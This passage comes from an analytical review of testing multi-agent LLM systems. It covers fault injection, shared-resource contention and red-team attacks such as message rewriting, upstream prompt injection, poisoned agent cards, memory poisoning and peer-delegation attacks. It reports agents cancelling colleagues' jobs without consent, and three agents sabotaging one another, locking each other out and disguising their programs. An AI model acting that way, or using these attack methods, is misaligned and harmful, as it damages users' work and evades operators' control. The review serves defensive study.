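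Even a mild fault can have large effects. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second, on 30 programming tasks with five runs each. In a demonstration with two agents, the delay added an average of 1.3 seconds to the run. In ChatDev, where several agents design, write and test a program by exchanging messages, it added an average of 59 seconds. The median was only 6.6 seconds, so a few slow runs account for most of that average. ChatDev's conversations differ from run to run even without a fault, so some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation.

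### Messages that arrive wrong

*When Messages Go Wrong* is a much larger study, with more than 29,000 runs. Its taxonomy has 29 categories, drawn from 31 technical standards and earlier papers. Twenty are faults in the underlying network, from damaged bits to dropped connections. Seven describe what the receiving agent gets: a message may arrive late, never arrive, arrive twice, be out of order or out of date, lack required content, break the agreed format, or read normally but have a changed meaning. The other two cover the consequences, either a breakdown in the work, such as a timeout, or a plan or decision based on bad information.

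Network faults poorly predicted what the agents would receive. Of 3,600 runs with a network fault, 36% showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked, and a fixed delay sometimes produced a late message and sometimes a timeout. A tester who wants to know how agents handle an incomplete message will therefore learn more by removing part of the message than by disturbing the network.

In the main experiment, a program intercepted messages between agents, changed a message in transit, and checked that the changed version had arrived. It did this when one agent asked another to do something, when a tool call returned its result, and when a worker handed its evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. Messages in the fault-free runs passed through the same program unchanged.

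The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. The experiments used three models in turn, one from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, in three arrangements of agents. In the sequential arrangement, a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision-maker form a chain. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor delegates to a worker and judges the result. The "flat" arrangement is the sequential chain plus a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker.

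The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. For many tasks, a run counted as successful only if the right supporting evidence arrived along with the right answer, so the failures include some runs that reached the correct answer. In one forum task, for example, the final answer was correct, but the run failed because a message had lost three fields of evidence. This rule makes more sense for an agent that must justify a rollback than for one that looks up a book title.

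#### Failures with no error message

Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The silent share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, 26.3% when its meaning had changed, and zero when the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. An engineer who tests only by dropping and delaying messages will mostly see failures that produce an error, and may conclude that the system's alarms work well.

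The flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Most of that advantage is due to the experiment's design, because the direct route carries a copy of the evidence from before the fault strikes. When the fault struck earlier, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. Engineers can still use the result, since switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs in a matched comparison, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

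A tester who checked only the final result could also miss a problem. In one follow-up test, every flat run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence along the way.

#### The same fault in different work

No single fault was the worst for every kind of task. In the flat arrangement, changing a message's meaning ruined 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs, while removing part of the content ruined 53.0% of shopping runs and every software repair. Timing also mattered in website administration, where the worker looks at the site repeatedly and can often replace a lost observation. Of 110 runs with the DeepSeek model that lost an observation in the sequential or hierarchical arrangement, 82 obtained a later one, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that did not obtain a later one all failed. A company therefore cannot take its list of faults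 from someone else's results, and the shop's engineers would have to find out for themselves which messages its agents can do without.

The researchers also tried to protect the agents. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates dealt with delivery faults, while checking evidence and fetching it again dealt with content faults. They then widened the fault, with 18 runs for each condition. When it corrupted only the first handoff of evidence, the protections rescued all 18 sequential runs. When it also corrupted the replacement evidence, they rescued none. The flat arrangement survived that wider fault, but all 18 of its runs failed when the fault reached every route. An accidental fault is unlikely to affect all of a message's backup routes, but an attacker who knows about them would try to corrupt them all.

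### Stopped agents, scrambled text and failing tools

Agents can also stop working. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) terminated agents at random, scrambled the words of their instructions, scrambled their outputs, and then combined all three, which is similar to Patil's composite phase. They used two sets of programming tasks, a set of tool-use tasks and a set of difficult science questions, ran each method three times, and gave every agent the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

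Systems without a recovery mechanism did badly. MetaGPT, whose agents take the roles of a software company's staff, completed 70.5% of tasks that involved programs with a graphical interface, but only 7.4% when agents stopped at random and none with all three faults at once. MA-Mesh, a recovery layer that the researchers built themselves, attaches a monitor to each agent, has the monitors judge one another's agents, and replaces an agent that stays silent or keeps producing poor work. Its corresponding figures were 75.3%, 71.1% and 65.7%.

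MA-Mesh's reported average advantage is 32.5 percentage points over C+I, an earlier system with special agents that challenge and inspect the others' work. C+I was a weak baseline in some of these tests. On the graphical programs with agents stopping at random, it scored 4.5%, while another system, EvoMAC, scored 48.0%. MA-Mesh still led EvoMAC by 23 points, so a recovery mechanism seems to help a good deal, though less than the comparison with C+I suggests.

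*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested single agents, so it corresponds to Patil's first phase and offers no evidence about sharing. It made tools time out, refuse requests or return partial data while agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and processed orders. It covered 1,280 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both of which their makers have long since replaced. Gupta names rate limits as the most harmful fault. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 96.25% with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80. The benchmark's most quoted result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from breaking any tool.

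MAS-FIRE (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), like AgentChaos, gives testers more kinds of fault to choose from. It includes communication faults in a broader classification of failures among agents.

Nearly all the injected faults in this work affect messages, tools or individual agents. They provide little evidence about what happens when every component works and two agents try to use the same resource.

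### One budget and several users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created that situation in 77 scenarios. Each user had a separate agent, and the agents shared a resource that could not satisfy everyone. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. They tested up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually with 20 runs per scenario. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Two of the researchers did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the third works at Anthropic.

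The table gives results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. Scores for the API key and the merge queue are shares of the best achievable value. In the clinic, the score is the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost the slot got a new one.

| Environment | Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages | Effective fix |
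|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Overnight budget for running research jobs | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | Telling agents the order of priority and which change to leave out |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Strict instructions on booking urgent patients |
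| Personal assistant | A group food order or trip booking | Honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The coordinator did best in every environment before the researchers added any fixes. Its lead cannot come from skill at the individual jobs, because the researchers chose requests that a current model can handle on its own. The teams sharing an API key did even worse when they could not message each other, reaching 7% and 2% of the best achievable value.

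#### Too much demand and nobody to set priorities

In one API key scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Each user told their own agent how important their jobs were, but no agent was responsible for ranking all the jobs. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

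Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank a colleague's job without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. The average was 0.59 for Sonnet 5, and Opus 5 never did it. Sonnet 5 was also used to classify what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check its classifications against human judgements. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that measured only the total work completed would have rewarded agents for stopping or shrinking their colleagues' jobs.

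#### Knowing and acting

More communication did not always help. Agents at the clinic could read shared patient notes, and in comparable runs, Opus 5 teams did better with the notes alone (81.0%) than with notes and direct messages (69.5%). Missing information was not the usual problem for these teams. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run for 80% of the patients who missed their deadline. Many of the patients who missed their deadline got a later appointment because the agent did not move a routine one to free an earlier slot.

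The food orders and trip bookings failed in a way that resembles the race for database connections. One user might ask for only a side dish, or offer to pay more than an even share. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order, that request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in its working context at checkout in only 47% to 67%. In the other runs, the agent ordered before reading the request. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had read it, and 19% to 36% of the time when they had not.

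Written rules against early checkout helped, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference. When the researchers repeated runs that had failed, agents honoured the request in 47.4% of the Opus 5 runs with a lead, compared with 45.5% of those with no change. Making the software refuse a checkout while messages were unread raised the share to 73.1%. As with the connection pool, the effective fix stopped agents from acting on an outdated check.

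Adding a lead agent was one of the best fixes for the API key but did not help at the checkout, so a team that adopts a fix from elsewhere has to test it again. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams with the new instructions reached 95.3% and overtook the coordinator's 84.3%, but this comparison favors the teams because the coordinator had not received those instructions.

Patil's multi-agent interference phase could expose all of these failures, provided testers measure the group's outcome as well as each agent's deviation score. Such tests take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running all 74 benchmark scenarios once, with a team of Opus 5 agents that can message each other, takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

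### Agents that make the same choice

Agents built on the same model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, which can make a minor shortage serious. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

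Each agent acted sensibly for itself. A load test with a realistic number of requests would not have revealed the problem, because the agents created the load in response to the shortage. The shop could test for this problem by shrinking its connection pool while all three agents are running. This is ordinary fault injection and needs no attacker.

The same tendency shows up in harmless ways. When 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. These results give some experimental support to the theoretical worry that agents with a common model will fail together. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

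In the same series of game-building tests, groups of up to 80 agents shared a code repository. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In the groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on shared files and still completed a high proportion of their changes. A system may pass a contention test because its agents have stopped sharing, and that result will not hold if a later task forces them to share.

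### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents cannot all succeed, using a controlled version of behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite the back end of one web service, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They worked on separate machines, but all had access to the machine that ran the service, with enough authority to shut each other out. Each run lasted up to four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

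Every model tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction. The agents began protecting their own changes and sabotaging the others'. They cut off each other's access, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own so the others would leave them alone. Nobody had told them to attack anything, and the only fault was that three legitimate instructions contradicted each other.

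The researchers sorted the runs into four groups. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some through passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and the rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually ended in one of the first three ways within two hours.

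Newer models thus seem better at stopping a fight, although the 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents won by force before undoing their actions and agreeing to a truce. If the program had been the shop's checkout service, customers would have been affected before the truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

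The truces varied in quality. In many, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the contradiction and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral but still favour Rust. Three copies of one company's model may also agree more easily than agents from three different companies would.

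### Agents as each other's adversaries

Much of the harm in these experiments did not require malice, and testers can find it by running several agents together under pressure. This supports Patil's third and fourth phases. It also weakens the case for a red team, since testers would find overloaded queues, ignored messages and cancelled jobs without one.

The fight over the web service is harder to classify because it began as contention, but the agents behaved like attackers. They watched their rivals, guessed at their intentions and worked around their defences. A tester who wants to see how a system copes with a hostile agent inside it could therefore give two ordinary agents incompatible orders and observe what happens. The same fixes can also address both contention and attacks. If the shop's cost-cutting agent has no permission to disable the deployment agent, it cannot do so, whether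 the two are in conflict or an attacker has taken control of it.

Patil's deviation score might detect such a fight. An agent that starts cutting off access would probably deviate fully on tool calls and data access, for a total score of 0.55. That falls in the "Critical" band, which calls for human review. But the testers would have to think of giving the agents contradictory orders, which her multi-agent interference phase does not require.

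An agent in conflict with other agents is a limited stand-in for an attacker. It starts inside the system with a valid account, so the experiment doesn't test how an outsider would get in. It damages whatever blocks its task and has no reason to copy the customer database.

The fault-injection studies have a different limitation, because the tester chooses the fault in advance. Lee and colleagues scrambled agents' outputs at random and also had a malicious agent write misleading content into them. Their results give some idea of how much more harm a hostile author can do. The table shows the share of programming tasks completed under each condition. RTADev is a system that checks each new output against earlier ones.

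| System | Graphical programs, random | Graphical programs, malicious | Web programs, random | Web programs, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTADev | 33.9% | 20.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| C+I | 47.4% | 4.4% | 14.0% | 4.1% |
| MA-Mesh | 67.9% | 52.1% | 54.1% | 44.4% |

All three systems did worse against malicious outputs than against randomly damaged ones on both sets of tasks. C+I and MA-Mesh also identified a smaller share of the affected agents when the outputs were malicious, although RTADev identified a larger share. On the graphical programs, MA-Mesh identified 82% of the affected agents when the damage was random and 56% when it was malicious. The comparison is rough, because heavier random damage or less convincing malicious outputs might have removed the difference. When the researchers altered the agents' role descriptions instead, the results were inconsistent, and on web programs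 RTADev and C+I did slightly better against the malicious version.

MA-Mesh's results also depend on its monitors, which Lee and colleagues assume keep working throughout. An attacker who failed to get a false output past a monitor might try to disable the monitor, which the experiment does not cover. Anthropic separately gave agents a source that lied at a fixed rate, but such a source does not change its lies when an agent becomes suspicious.

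Open conflict is also easier to notice than many attacks. The three agents fought over a program whose language kept changing as each tried to keep its own version in use. An intruder trying to steal the shop's customer records would have reason to keep the checkout working, since a failure could draw attention.

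## What experiments with an attacker have found

Researchers who attack agents usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their stated goal. The rate depends on what the researchers count as success and what access the attacker starts with. Someone who can rewrite an agent's incoming messages has a large advantage over a customer with a complaint form, so an 80% success rate would mean something different for each.

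### Rewriting messages to one agent

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read and change every message sent to one agent, the victim, but cannot alter the other agents, the messages between them, or any tools or databases. The attacker knows the group's task but not which models the agents use or which agents talk to each other.

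A language model plays the attacker. It reads a message on its way to the victim, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and writes a new instruction suited to the victim's role. This is a red-team exercise because each attempt builds on the last, although a fault-injection tool could work at the same point between two agents.

The groups had three to six agents, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers built them with two toolkits, AutoGen and Camel, and gave them biology and physics exams and short programming problems. In some runs, the attacker tried to plant a specific result, either a false answer label in an exam or an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. In others, it tried to make the group refuse the task. The table shows the attacker's success rates against the AutoGen groups and their range across the task sets.

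| Network | False exam label | Planted code | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (each agent hears only from the previous one) | 87.6–93.1% | 95.2–96.9% | 85.9–96.3% |
| Tree (lower agents report to supervisors) | 40.7–45.4% | 90.4–90.5% | 74.1–93.7% |
| Fully connected | 43.9–50.9% | 92.4–96.3% | 87.3–94.9% |
| Random connections | 40.8–51.5% | 76.8–82.6% | 65.8–89.2% |

Across both toolkits, success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% and exceeded 70% in 50 of the 64 settings. The highest rates for planted code (98.5%) and for refusal (99.3%) both came from Camel chains. The researchers knew of no benchmark for this kind of attack, so they did not compare theirs with others. They also did not test a defence.

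Planted code got through more often than false exam labels, probably because the extra function didn't break the rest of the program, so the other agents had little reason to object. An attacker at the shop would have the same advantage with a change that copies customer data without affecting the checkout.

He and colleagues also tried to plant the function in two existing systems that write software. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, they succeeded 75.7% to 100% of the time, whichever agent's messages they rewrote. In ChatDev, they never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time through the chief technology officer and programmer, which both help write the code. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which limits what a false message can change. A red team that intercepted only the chief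 executive's messages would have wrongly reported that ChatDev resists the attack.

A low success rate can also mean that the attacker was weak. In fully connected AutoGen groups, success with false biology labels rose from 13.6% to 43.9% when the researchers made the attacker more persuasive by adding claims of expertise, better evidence and firmer demands. A stronger attacking model also did better, while groups with stronger models resisted more. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that adapts its tampering over several rounds. The paper reports high success rates and says the attack's changes are harder to notice than those of earlier methods.

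### Why the shape of the network matters

If an attacker rewrites what the second agent in a chain reads, the third agent cannot independently check what the first one wrote. In a fully connected group, the third agent also receives the first agent's messages directly, so it can compare the two accounts. This probably explains why the attack produced false exam labels about 90% of the time in AutoGen chains and about half as often in fully connected groups. The difference mostly disappeared for planted code and refusals. In three of the eight AutoGen comparisons, the attack succeeded slightly more often in fully connected groups than in chains.

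The attacker's position mattered at least as much. Agents in the fully connected groups spoke in a fixed order, and the attacker's success rate with false biology labels rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when it rewrote messages to the last speaker instead of the second. In a tree, the rate rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the attacker targeted a low-level agent's supervisor instead of the agent itself. Extra connections therefore offer little protection if the attacker can reach the agent that speaks last.

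*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) came to a different conclusion about chains. In many settings, chains were harder to attack, while star-shaped networks, where all messages pass through a central agent, were easy to attack. The attack works only if a particular piece of text reaches an agent that the attacker has already compromised, and in a long chain the text can be lost at many points. If each agent passed it on 80% of the time, for example, it would survive six handoffs only 26% of the time.

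The two results are compatible because He and colleagues' attacker starts next to the victim, so its text arrives intact. A chain of agents is more vulnerable to an attacker in the middle than to text that has to travel its whole length. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks* warns against judging a system's safety from tests of a single arrangement of agents, and testers should vary the attacker's starting point for the same reason.

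The shop's network resembles a star with the shared notes store at its centre.

*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that changes a system's shape when it comes under attack. With GPT-4o, the defence reduced toxic output by 58%, while the agents still succeeded at more than 90% of their work. It might do less for the shop, where the harm is an unwanted rollback rather than toxic text.

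### Text that agents pass on themselves

An attacker may not need access to any channel. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), the attacker controls only material that the system's outermost agents read, much as a customer controls the text of a complaint. The attack counts as successful only if this material passes through several agents and then causes the intended effect. The researchers tested three systems (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL), each in five network shapes, and the attack succeeded 40% to 78% of the time. These rates are lower than most in He and colleagues' study, but many more people could get the access this attack requires.

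A prototype defence blocked 94.8% of the attacks. An attacker who can keep trying might still get one through.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains how such an attack spreads. A compromised agent includes the harmful text in its ordinary output, so its peers receive it through the normal channels and can pass it on. The survey cites an experiment in which one altered image, given to a single agent, took over more than a million others this way. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, it grows from one to a million in only 20 rounds. At the shop, a single relay would carry text from the monitoring agent to the agent that can restart production.

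An agent can read an attacker's text while it is choosing which agents to work with. Agents that use the A2A protocol publish "agent cards", which describe what they can do. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) considers an attacker who registers a web domain, which is cheap, and publishes a card with harmful instructions in its free-text fields. The lead agent reads the card before sending the other agent any work. The attacker could also break into a legitimate provider's domain and replace its card. A list of approved providers would not help in that case.

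### Planted documents in shared memory

Shared memory lets an attack outlast the session it began in. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) models three agents that prepare reports for a company. One retrieves policies from a document store, another summarises what they require, and the third writes the report for executives. By default, the agents trust every document in the store as company knowledge.

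The attacker's document enters the store without any record of its origin, so it has the same standing as a genuine policy. The store returns the few documents closest in meaning to an agent's query. Because the attacker wrote the document to resemble the agents' queries, the store keeps returning it in later sessions. Filters that check the retrieved text classify it as safe. If the agents also save their finished work in the store, the new documents can repeat the false rule and appear to confirm it.

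Patil's context poisoning phase could reproduce part of this. An engineer can put an outdated policy in the store and see whether the agents follow it. But the agents retrieve an outdated policy only when a query happens to match it, whereas an attacker designs the planted policy to match.

Persistence also makes a modest success rate more serious. Suppose the shop's agents retrieve a planted note in 60% of their sessions and act on it in 20% of those, so that harm follows in 12% of sessions. Over ten independent sessions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 72%, though the attacker planted the note only once. Red teams that attack shared memory therefore need to report separately how often the planted text was saved, how often an agent retrieved it and how often an agent acted on it.

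*The Misattribution Gap* is named for the wrong conclusion investigators may reach afterwards. The session log records an agent's prohibited output but no alert or unusual event, so investigators would probably blame the model or suspect that the agents were secretly coordinating. They might then replace the model and leave the document in the store, where the new model would find it. The paper proposes a defence that addresses the default trust given to everything in the store.

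### Attacks on capacity

Some attacks stop agents from working instead of misleading them. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that blocks one agent and then spreads to others, and call for defences designed for agents that collaborate. A limit on each agent's computing time may not contain such an attack, because the total computing time keeps growing as the attack reaches more agents.

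The refusals in He and colleagues' study affect users in much the same way but don't exhaust any resource. An agent that refuses a task as too risky probably uses less computing time than usual, so it wouldn't trigger an overload alarm. The shop would have to notice that its agents had stopped finishing their work.

An attacker can also be a full member of a group that shares money. In a preliminary simulation, ten language-model agents decided over 30 rounds how to invest common funds. Some tried to increase the funds, while others had instructions to reduce them while appearing reasonable. The experimenters varied the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90% and compared three procedures: a vote by every agent, decisions by elected representatives, and voting in which agents could delegate their votes according to performance.

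Decision-making broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high, but the saboteurs kept drifting towards cooperation despite their instructions. The result may therefore be due as much to the models playing saboteurs badly as to the voting procedures working well. A red team that uses language models as attackers has to check that they are still attacking before it concludes that the system can resist attack.

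### Trusted peers and borrowed authority

An agent that lacks a credential can ask for help from one that has it. Dreadnode's *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from a company that sells security testing, illustrates this risk with a financial firm. An intake agent passes requests to a reconciliation agent, which passes work to a treasury agent that can transfer money. The treasury agent refuses a stranger's request to pay an unknown account, but makes the payment when an agent it trusts forwards the same request as a routine note.

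Dreadnode built a program called ATLAS to find such routes. ATLAS first probes a system's defences, including how readily its agents accept delegated work. It then chooses how to phrase a harmful request and whether to place it in a message to the first agent, in a tool's output, or in a message between agents. It revises these choices after each attempt. If an agent agrees to the request but does nothing, ATLAS tries to get another agent to carry it out.

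The *ATLAS* paper tested this attack with 25 harmful objectives in four simulated settings: financial operations, software development, healthcare and a security centre. It compared ATLAS with three other attack methods on four target models.

| Attack method | Success rate | Queries per objective |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 85.9% | 5.7 |
| GOAT | 82.5% | 10.7 |
| TAP | 75.3% | 9.3 |
| Crescendo | 63.1% | 10.7 |

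Knowledge of the network let ATLAS use 47% fewer queries than GOAT, but it raised the success rate by only 3.4 percentage points. A company that already tests its agents with a good general attack method might therefore find most of the same weaknesses, though more slowly. Because the experiment compares attack methods, it doesn't show whether a group of agents is easier to attack than a single agent with the same tools.

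The choice of model made a much larger difference. In a wider test of ten models, attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 38.6% against GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks. Opus 4.6 is more capable than either OpenAI model, so its result does not fit the "capability–security inversion" the paper describes, in which more capable models are less secure. Older results, including those of He and colleagues with GPT-4o, may greatly overstate how easily an attacker could mislead some current models. They may still be about right for companies that run their agents on cheaper models.

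#### What a peer can obtain

Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Red Teaming* claims that an agent that refuses a request from outside will often carry it out for a peer it trusts. The overall ATLAS rates do not measure this, because they combine attacks through peers with attacks by other routes. A test of the claim would give the same agent the same request from an outsider and from a peer, keep everything else unchanged, and compare how often the agent refuses. The shop could easily test its deployment agent this way, using a request to roll back a working release.

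Dreadnode's practice systems also let testers insert text directly into a message between agents. This is a sensible way to test the receiving agent, but an outsider would first have to get the sending agent to pass the text on, and a success rate for direct insertion doesn't measure that step.

The scoring is stricter than in many tests. According to Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent*, most categories of attack count as successful only if an agent actually runs a dangerous tool. For some tools the program also checks the details, so a transfer within the company does not count. The exceptions are memory poisoning and attacks that change an agent's goal, which succeed if the agent merely agrees in words. A success rate that includes these categories may therefore count attacks in which the agent took no harmful action.

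Results from *TAMAS*, a collection of test cases for multi-agent systems, also suggest that agents rely too much on claims of identity. The early version used 250 attack cases of five types to test five models in three AutoGen arrangements. Impersonation succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 27% to 67% for the other types. A later version has 300 cases, six attack types and ten models.

Delegation can also hide the purpose of a task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora et al., 2025) found that systems with a central agent become less robust when that agent gives the others only small, separate instructions. An agent that sees only one harmless-looking step cannot recognise the harmful plan and refuse it. Engineers often have good reasons to give each agent as little information as possible, such as preventing leaks, but doing so may weaken the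 system's defence against misuse.

#### Checks on identity

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that every request pass through a single checkpoint, which runs outside the agent's model and has rules that prompts cannot override. Each organisation issues certificates to its agents, and the checkpoint verifies them on every request. The paper examines which identity or policy check stops each of 14 attack scenarios. The system would be hard to use with the shop's current setup, because its three agents share one credential that doesn't identify which of them made a request.

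ATI is not designed to stop instructions hidden in the data a request carries. In Dreadnode's example, the reconciliation agent did send the note to the treasury agent, so a check of the sender would find nothing wrong. Dreadnode recommends recording where each instruction originally came from and asking a human to approve high-impact actions, whichever agent requests them. Human approval looks more dependable, provided the person sees enough of the history to recognise a false request.

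### Honest errors and dishonest members

Agents can sometimes protect themselves by comparing sources. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest sources. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

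Agents can also be too suspicious of each other. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the facts that pointed to the right one, so the group had to trust those members over the apparent consensus. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A defence that teaches agents to distrust a lone dissenter could stop a liar, but it could also make the group ignore the one agent that has noticed a real problem.

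In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the damage done by clumsy and malicious agents in the same systems. To simulate a clumsy agent, they used a program that inserted errors into every message from one agent, by default in 20% of the lines or sentences. To simulate a malicious one, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but introduced errors that the others would not notice. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of answers, and scored each task from 0 to 100.

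With GPT-3.5, inserted errors and the rewritten agent did similar damage, lowering the average score by 12.12 and 11.42 points respectively. With GPT-4o, inserted errors lowered it by 11.28 points and the rewritten agent by 18.22. The researchers suggest that the rewritten agent did less damage with GPT-3.5 because the model lost track of its secret instructions, especially when other agents asked it to correct its mistakes. GPT-4o followed the instructions more reliably. If the researchers are right, fault injection may increasingly understate the harm from a hostile agent as models improve.

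The comparison has limits. The program made errors at a fixed rate, while the rewritten agent could make any number, so part of the difference may come from the number of errors and not from how well the agent hid them. The rewritten agent also had no harmful goal more specific than doing its job badly, whereas someone attacking the shop might want every part of its work to go well except one transfer of customer data.

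The inserted errors sometimes improved results. In one system, where two agents debate and a third judges, the largest gain was 12.1% with GPT-3.5 and 4.2% with GPT-4o. Hierarchical systems were the most resilient, losing an average of 5.5 points, compared with 10.5 for flat systems and 23.7 for linear ones. The results for chains from He and colleagues are consistent with this.

The researchers also tested two defences together, instructing agents to challenge the messages they received and adding an inspector that corrected messages in transit. In the two more vulnerable systems they chose for this test, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. C+I, which works in a similar way, did badly against malicious outputs in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a company should test such a defence on its own system before relying on it.

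The results with GPT-4o and Lee and colleagues' comparison of random and malicious outputs both give some support for a separate test with a hostile agent. Neither study shows that the test needs an outside red team, because in both the researchers used a program to create the hostile behaviour.

### From success rates to risk

Even a success rate near 100% does not mean that an attack is likely. For a single attack, the chance of harm is roughly

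chance that someone tries × chance that they get the necessary access × success rate with that access.

Controlled studies measure only how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has the access it requires. Suppose a determined attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of the incoming messages of a shop's agent, and then succeeds 96% of the time. The attacker's overall chance of success is just under 1%. If another attack works only 40% of the time but needs only a complaint form, a customer who tries it has a 40% chance. The shop should fix the second weakness first, although it would rank lower in a table of success rates.

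An attacker with enough access to intercept agents' messages may also have no need to. For example, an intruder who can rewrite the mailbox files of a Claude Code team can probably read or change other files on the same computer, and so has little need to persuade an agent to do it. Interception is a more realistic threat when agents run on different companies' servers and send messages over a network, which is the kind of system He and colleagues had in mind.

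The results are still useful, even though the attacker had generous access. They are evidence against the common hope that the other agents in a group will notice when one of them starts to pass on bad instructions. They also help a company estimate how far the damage from a break-in could spread, which it needs to know even if break-ins are rare. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* reported success rates of 40% to 78% without privileged access, so generous access is not the only reason attacks often succeed.

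Attack success rates measured in the laboratory can also be lower than a real attacker would achieve. When He and colleagues made the attacker more persuasive, its success with false labels in fully connected groups tripled, and a real attacker might spend weeks on the wording. But a real company may have human approvals, spending limits or security staff that a simulated one lacks. Exercises on working agents, such as *Agents of Chaos*, show better what attackers can reach.

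A red team also has to find failures that simpler tests miss, and its success rate alone cannot show whether it does. He et al. did not compare their attack with random changes to the same messages, so their figures do not show how much an adaptive attacker added. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, simple, non-adaptive changes to messages made most runs fail, although making a task fail is much easier than producing a result the attacker chose. The shop could measure what an attacker adds for its own agents by giving a fault-injection program and an attacker the same starting access and number of runs, then counting the harmful actions that only the attacker produced.

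## What live exercises and incidents have shown

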